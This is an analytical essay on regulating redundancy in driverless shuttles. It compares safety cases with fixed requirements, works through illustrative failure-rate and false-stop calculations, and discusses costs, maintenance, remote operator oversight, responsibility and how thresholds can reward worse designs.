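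Shared guidance on what evidence to provide would make scrutiny more consistent, but it was not ready when the forum adopted the rules. Negotiators expected to discuss it in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation No. 185 could have been in force for over a month by March 2027. The guidance will create no new obligations. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a new workshop began in October 2026 where countries can compare their interpretations.

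Safety cases are also hard to compare. One robotaxi company might rely on duplicate computers and another on low speeds and a large team of remote supervisors. Both could persuade an authority that the remaining risk is reasonable, but a city choosing between them would have no common scale. With SORA, someone who has never seen a drone's design can tell that a level V approval required much more than a level II one.

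The most serious objection is that the company that wants to sell the vehicle supplies most of the evidence. Suppose each of two brake channels fails with probability 0.001, and the manufacturer assumes that 1% of failures have a shared cause. The beta-factor formula then puts the probability that both fail at about 0.000011. If the true share is 10%, the probability is about 0.0001, or about nine times as high. An outsider may have no data to dispute the 1%. The FAA was in a similar position when it relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to a fault within four seconds.

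Monitoring after sale is a partial remedy. It can expose a bad assumption about common failures fairly quickly, but it takes longer for rare ones, such as the error that made the Cruise car pull over after its collision. Penalties also help. The British Act makes it a crime for companies to give false safety information or withhold it, but this does not deter a company that sincerely believes an optimistic estimate.

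A better arrangement would keep the safety case and add a few fixed requirements. The rules could ban designs in which a single failure leaves people in danger with no person or system able to act, as SORA's higher levels and the airliner rules ban designs in which a single failure can be fatal. Manufacturers could use a standard form to report the failure rates and shares of common-cause failures they assume, so that authorities could compare them. An authority that receives an approval could also be allowed to choose some faults and test how the vehicle responds. These additions would make approval slower and more expensive, but would still let the manufacturer decide how to protect people.

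Fixed requirements can be evaded too. Under any kind of rule, the easiest way is usually to misstate the fact that determines the required level, and the person who knows that fact best often has a reason to misstate it. The table compares five kinds of rule, including the AI Act's requirement that two people confirm a face-recognition match.

| Kind of rule | What fixes the level | Who sets it | How anyone checks it | How to evade it |
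|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity ceiling (airliners) | The harm a failure could do | The regulator sets the ceilings, and the manufacturer classifies each failure | Analysis and tests, many of them by the manufacturer's own staff | Put a dangerous failure in a mild class |
| Equipment class (ships that hold position by computer) | The faults the ship must survive | IMO defines the classes, and the shipping company and customer usually choose one | Inspections and trials of the equipment | Choose too low a class, or keep working after losing redundancy |
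| Operational risk (drones under SORA) | The drone's size and speed, the people below and the aircraft nearby | The operator calculates it, and the authority reviews it | Declarations at low levels, EASA certificates at high ones | Underestimate the number of people below |
| Safety case (driverless vehicles under Regulation No. 185) | An argument that the remaining risk is reasonable | The manufacturer, if the authority agrees | Audits, tests and monitoring after sale | Choose favourable assumptions or a lenient authority |
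| Named human check (face recognition under the AI Act) | The type of decision | The legislature | Records that two people confirmed the match | Let the second person copy the first |

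## What designers gain and lose as the required level rises

Any of these rules could require a small driverless shuttle to have more than one way to stop. Suppose the shuttle carries up to 16 passengers around a town at about 20 km/h, ten hours a day and 300 days a year. Each of its channels can both detect the need to stop and apply the brakes. In each hour, a channel has a 0.0001 chance of a dangerous failure, after which it can no longer stop the shuttle, and a 0.001 chance of stopping it for no reason. Of each kind of failure, 5% have a cause that affects all the channels. These figures are illustrative and do not describe a real vehicle.

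| Design | Dangerous failures per hour | False stops per hour | Dangerous failures a year in 100 shuttles | False stops a year in 100 shuttles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 30 | 300 |
| Two channels, either of which can stop it | about 0.000005 | about 0.002 | 1.5 | 600 |
| Two-out-of-three vote, with two control centres | about 0.000005 | about 0.00005 | 1.5 | 15 |

The table's figures for dangerous failures come from the beta-factor model. Its figures for false stops come from formulas that Ye (2020) derives for industrial safety systems in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*. The table assumes that technicians test every channel daily and that, if a channel sends false signals, they repair it within about an hour.

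The second channel makes dangerous failures 20 times rarer, and nearly all that remain come from causes the channels share. The third channel does not reduce dangerous failures further, but it improves availability by making false stops 40 times rarer than with two channels. The second control centre changes neither rate, because the channels are on board, but it can help passengers and restart the shuttle when the first centre is down.

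The two-out-of-three vote may be slightly less safe than two channels, because it fails if a shared cause disables only two of its three channels. *Use of the PDS method for railway applications*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, allows for this by multiplying the rate of shared failures by 2.4. A draft of IEC 61508 used 1.5. With these corrections, the vote would have between 0.0000075 and 0.000012 dangerous failures per hour.

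The assumption that 5% of failures have a shared cause may also be optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It concluded that calculations should treat 11% to 20% of hidden dangerous failures as having a shared cause, depending on the equipment, instead of the 5% to 7% in a standard handbook. At 15%, both redundant shuttles would have three times as many dangerous failures as the table shows. The review covered equipment such as valves and gas detectors, not shuttle brakes, and results varied widely between installations, but a designer with no better data should at least repeat the calculation at 15%.

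### False stops can injure people

On 20 February 2020, a driverless shuttle in Columbus, Ohio, stopped suddenly at 7.1 miles per hour. A passenger slid from her seat to the floor and sought medical attention. *Connected Electric Autonomous Vehicles (CEAV)* (2024), an account by the city's transport programme, Smart Columbus, attributes the stop to a slight steering deviation, which broke one of the rules the shuttle had to satisfy to keep driving. US regulators then suspended passenger service on 16 shuttles from the same French manufacturer, EasyMile, in ten states (Insurance Journal, 2020).

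*Autonomous Shuttle Operation for Vulnerable Populations* (2024) describes similar trouble elsewhere, where shuttles braked hard when they lost satellite positioning or mistook steam for an obstacle. One of these stops slightly injured a standing passenger who was holding a support ring.

In the illustrative fleet, the second channel prevents 28.5 dangerous failures a year but adds 300 false stops. It will cause more injuries than it prevents if a false stop is more than about a tenth as likely as a dangerous failure to injure someone. That is quite possible with standing passengers, because a dangerous failure can injure someone only if the shuttle needs to stop before technicians find the fault. But the injuries differ in severity, and most people would accept several bruised passengers to avoid running over a pedestrian.

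A third channel is one remedy for false stops, but others are cheaper. EasyMile changed its rules, within established safety limits, to make sudden stops less frequent. It also had to install seat belts and an audio warning before its shuttles could carry passengers again. A shuttle could also brake more gently when a channel reports an internal fault than when it detects a person in the road.

False stops can also weaken the protection. Ye warns that staff who lose trust in a safety system may bypass it, and that every restart is another chance for human error. Uber also introduced its one-second delay on emergency braking in response to false alarms.

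### Cost, weight and power

Few public figures exist for the cost or weight of redundant brakes and steering. The consultancy PwC's study with the University of St. Gallen, *The Evolution of Shared Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), says that triple redundancy makes current sensor sets very expensive. It predicts that the next generation will carry only the necessary minimum.

Back-up staff could easily cost more than back-up equipment. PwC expects a 16-seat driverless shuttle to cover about 60,000 km a year and cost €2.73 per kilometre in 2035. It expects each driverless vehicle to need about half an employee across all functions. At that distance, if a third channel cost €10,000 and lasted five years, it would add about 3 cents per kilometre. If the second control centre needed another tenth of an employee per shuttle, at €60,000 a year for a full-time employee, it would add 10 cents per kilometre.

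A channel that must take over instantly has to run all the time, so it also drains the battery. One that draws 300 watts uses 3 kWh in a ten-hour day, a tenth of a 30 kWh battery. The operator then has to fit a larger battery, which adds weight, or charge the shuttle more often.

Designers have several ways to avoid duplicating everything. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* describes three full channels and a voter as too expensive for cars. The 2020 paper proposes two cheaper back-ups: a safety channel with simpler software and fewer sensors, and a sensorless emergency channel that only stops the vehicle. It gives no cost data to show how much this saves. Such an emergency channel would suit a shuttle at 20 km/h much better than a lorry on a motorway.

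Designers can also reduce the extra cost of redundancy by borrowing hardware from less important functions after a fault. Weiss (2023), in *Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems*, found that this cut that extra cost by 80% in one scenario. The critical functions kept their redundancy, but the others became less reliable. On the shuttle, the computer that runs the passenger displays could take over part of the driving, leaving the screens dark.

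Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, searched for savings in a model of a driverless vehicle and rejected any design that could not perform its required functions after a fault. Removing parts saved little, because a part that looks superfluous in normal driving may be essential after a failure. Moving sensors and combining functions saved more, and the best design reduced lifetime costs by 5.55%. The model's costs are synthetic, so this percentage is not a forecast for a real vehicle. The model is more useful for showing that the hardware a vehicle needs depends on what it must do after a fault. For example, a shuttle that is allowed to stop in its lane needs less hardware than one that must finish its route.

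### Identical or different channels

Identical channels are easier to run. Technicians need one stock of spare parts and one training course, and engineers have one program to update. Different channels require more of each, and a technician who rarely works on one of them is more likely to make a mistake on it.

Diversity lowers the share of common failures, but by an uncertain amount. Nero (2025), in *An Enhanced Vesely Approach for Common Cause Failure Analysis*, a preprint by an independent researcher, calculates that allowing for differences between channels lowers the effective share by 4% to 28%. For the shuttle, this would reduce it from 5% to between 4.8% and 3.6%. These figures come from a formula rather than measurements, and the reduction is small compared with the gap between 5% and the 11% to 20% that Hauge and colleagues suggest. Diversity is most attractive when the second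 channel is also simpler, like the emergency channel without sensors, because this saves the designer money.

### Hidden faults and maintenance

Dangerous faults can stay hidden between tests, so the redundant shuttles become less safe as tests become less frequent. The table shows their rates of dangerous failures per hour, assuming that 5% of channel failures have a shared cause. The single-channel shuttle has a rate of 0.0001 per hour.

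| Time between tests | Either of two can stop it | Two of three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| One day (10 hours of service) | 0.000005 | 0.000005 |
| One month (250 hours) | 0.000007 | 0.000012 |
| One year (3,000 hours) | 0.000026 | 0.000056 |

With yearly tests, the three-channel vote loses more than half its advantage over a single channel, and its failure rate is more than half the single channel's. It is affected more than the two-channel design because hidden faults in any two of its three channels make it fail.

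Tests may also miss some faults. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023), an industry guidance document, treats these faults as lasting until someone replaces the part. If the daily test misses one dangerous fault in ten and the operator replaces each channel after five years, missed faults will put a channel out of order about 7% of the time on average, and detected faults less than 0.05% of the time. Improving the test to catch more faults would help far more than running it twice a day.

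Maintenance can disable several channels, for example when a technician makes the same wrong adjustment to each. Testing the channels on different days gives technicians a chance to notice the first mistake before repeating it. It also halves the time that a shared fault in two channels stays hidden, provided that technicians check both whenever they find a fault in one.

The vote makes the shuttle stop less often but gives technicians more work. Three channels produce about 900 false signals a year across the fleet, compared with 300 for one channel, and technicians must attend to each signal. If a faulty channel waits a week for repair, or 70 hours of service, a second false signal in that time will stop the shuttle. The fleet would then have about 130 false stops a year instead of 15, so an operator that delays repairs would lose much of the benefit of the third channel.

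### More ways in for attackers

If intruders have a 1% chance of breaking into a given control centre in a year, two centres with equal powers give them almost a 2% chance of reaching the shuttles. The designer could require both centres to approve every command. An intruder would then have to break into both, but losing either centre would leave nobody able to move a stopped shuttle. The designer faces the same choice with two stopping channels.

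Designers could let either centre stop a shuttle but let only the centre in charge move it. An intruder in the standby centre could still strand passengers but could not drive them into traffic. The weak point would be the handover, because an intruder who could make the main centre appear to have failed might get the standby centre put in charge. Requiring a person to confirm the change through a separate channel would make this harder, but it would also slow the handover in a real emergency.

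### Operators with too little to do

Suppose 20 remote operators look after the 100 shuttles. Each operator deals with about 15 false stops a year with one channel per shuttle, 30 with two channels, and less than one with the vote. The vote is the most reliable design, but it gives operators the least practice at restarting a shuttle after a fault. They will hardly ever need to do it, though they will still handle blocked roads and confused passengers.

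It may also be the hardest to watch. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that an overseer needs the power to intervene, an understanding of the situation, self-control and suitable intentions. To show how self-control can fail, it gives the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.

How quickly remote operators lose their skill is uncertain, so designers cannot yet quantify this loss reliably. Drills are an obvious precaution. If each operator did one a month, there would be 240 drills a year compared with 15 real false stops, so nearly all of the operators' experience would come from the simulator. The drills would have to include difficult cases, such as a restart after two channels disagree with the third. Smart Columbus added simulated incidents to its operators' training after the passenger's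 fall.

### Who is responsible when several people can act

Ordinary reliability engineering has no equivalent of the tracing condition. In the third shuttle design, an operator in either centre might act, engineers have written voting rules that can overrule both operators, and managers decide how many people are on duty. The condition requires only one suitable person, so in theory extra people do no harm, but each may assume that somebody else is in charge, as Sagan argued about guards.

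*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) notes that responsibility for automated driving can be dispersed among government, regulators, manufacturers and the driver. Unclear roles make this worse. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes drivers who now supervise opaque systems but have little training and no clear definition of their job, which makes meaningful human control hard to achieve.

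Automatic overrides can have a similar effect. An operator who knows the vote will stop the shuttle may check the road less carefully, and the engineer who wrote the voting rules may assume that the operator is checking.

The usual reply is that good organisation can solve the problem by giving everyone a named role, putting one lead controller in charge of each shuttle at any moment, and recording every handover. Calvert likewise calls for clearly stated roles for people and machines.

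Suppose two channels report an obstacle and stop the shuttle on a busy street. The lead controller, in centre A, sees nothing on the camera and is about to restart the shuttle when the centre loses its connection. An operator in centre B accepts control 30 seconds later. The record shows exactly when the handover happened, but for those 30 seconds the lead controller was still responsible and could not act, even though the operator in centre B could.

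The gap is acceptable if the shuttle can safely stand still. Responsibility for the wait then traces to the named engineer who decided the shuttle should stay put, knowing where it would run. If the route includes a level crossing, that engineer should have given the shuttle a way to clear it without help.

If control transferred automatically as soon as the connection failed, the record would show no gap, but there would still be one in practice. The operator in centre B might be busy with another shuttle and unaware of the change, in which case the record would name somebody who did not meet the tracing condition. Before accepting control, this operator needs to know that two channels reported an obstacle and that the first controller disagreed. If that takes a minute per shuttle, and centre A was in charge of 50 shuttles, ten operators in centre B will need five minutes to accept them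 all.

One person must also have final authority. In its revised procedures, Smart Columbus told operators to limit moving a shuttle after an incident unless a supervisor or the police instructed them to. This is clearer than leaving the decision to the operator, but the supervisor and the police could give conflicting orders.

The reply therefore works reasonably well for the shuttle if it can wait safely and each person has time to understand what they are taking over. Without those conditions, nobody may be in control even if the paperwork is perfect.

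### When a threshold rewards the wrong design

Suppose a law requires two channels and counts a remote supervisor as one of them. A company with a single-channel shuttle could comply by having someone who already answers passengers' calls supervise it. If this person misses half of the dangerous failures, the rate of uncaught failures falls from 0.0001 to 0.00005 per hour. A second machine channel would reduce it to 0.000005. Both designs would comply, so the company has a financial incentive to use the supervisor, even though the second machine channel would make the shuttle ten times safer.

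A better rule would count a person as a channel only if they perform well enough in unannounced tests. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) offers a related check by estimating how much the person contributes to the outcome. Someone who depends entirely on automated information they cannot evaluate may contribute almost nothing.

A threshold based on size can be just as harmful. If the law requires a second channel only in shuttles with more than eight seats, a manufacturer may replace each 16-seat shuttle with two eight-seat ones. Together, the two single-channel shuttles have 0.0002 dangerous failures per hour, 40 times as many as one 16-seat shuttle with two channels. Each failure endangers fewer passengers but is no less dangerous to pedestrians.

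Limiting only dangerous failures would also distort the design. If the limit is 0.00001 per hour and 5% of failures have a shared cause, both redundant shuttles comply. The manufacturer can then choose the cheaper one, which makes 40 times as many false stops as the other. Regulators could borrow a requirement from IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industries, that designers specify a maximum rate of false stops for each safety function.

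### When strict rules keep safer vehicles off the road

Some costs of a higher level do not depend on the number of vehicles. Suppose the approval process and a second control centre together cost €10 million. Spread over five years, this adds 33 cents per kilometre for a fleet of 100 shuttles but €3.33 for a fleet of ten, more than doubling the €2.73 per kilometre that PwC forecasts. According to PwC, Europe's roughly 35 pilot projects each have fewer than 20 vehicles and already face fragmented approvals and high initial costs.

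If the shuttles never run, people will travel in vehicles with human drivers. Suppose that over a given distance human drivers injure ten people, single-channel shuttles injure five, and two-channel shuttles injure four. Requiring the second channel prevents one injury if every shuttle still runs. But if the requirement keeps more than a sixth of the shuttles off the road, total injuries rise.

This is a serious argument against unnecessary requirements, but companies can easily abuse it, because they know their costs better than regulators do and can threaten not to launch. It also assumes that the shuttle is safer than a human driver before the company has much evidence that it is. A cheap design can also keep shuttles off the road, as EasyMile found when its service was suspended in ten states after one passenger fell.

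Regulators could let small fleets start with one channel, low speeds and a trained attendant on board, and require more as the fleet grows. They would have to count every shuttle that runs the same software, or a company could stay below the limit by dividing its fleet among subsidiaries. Several towns could also share a control centre, which would spread the fixed cost over more shuttles. But a failure at the centre would then leave all those towns without remote help, so the savings would have to pay for a second centre that could take over.
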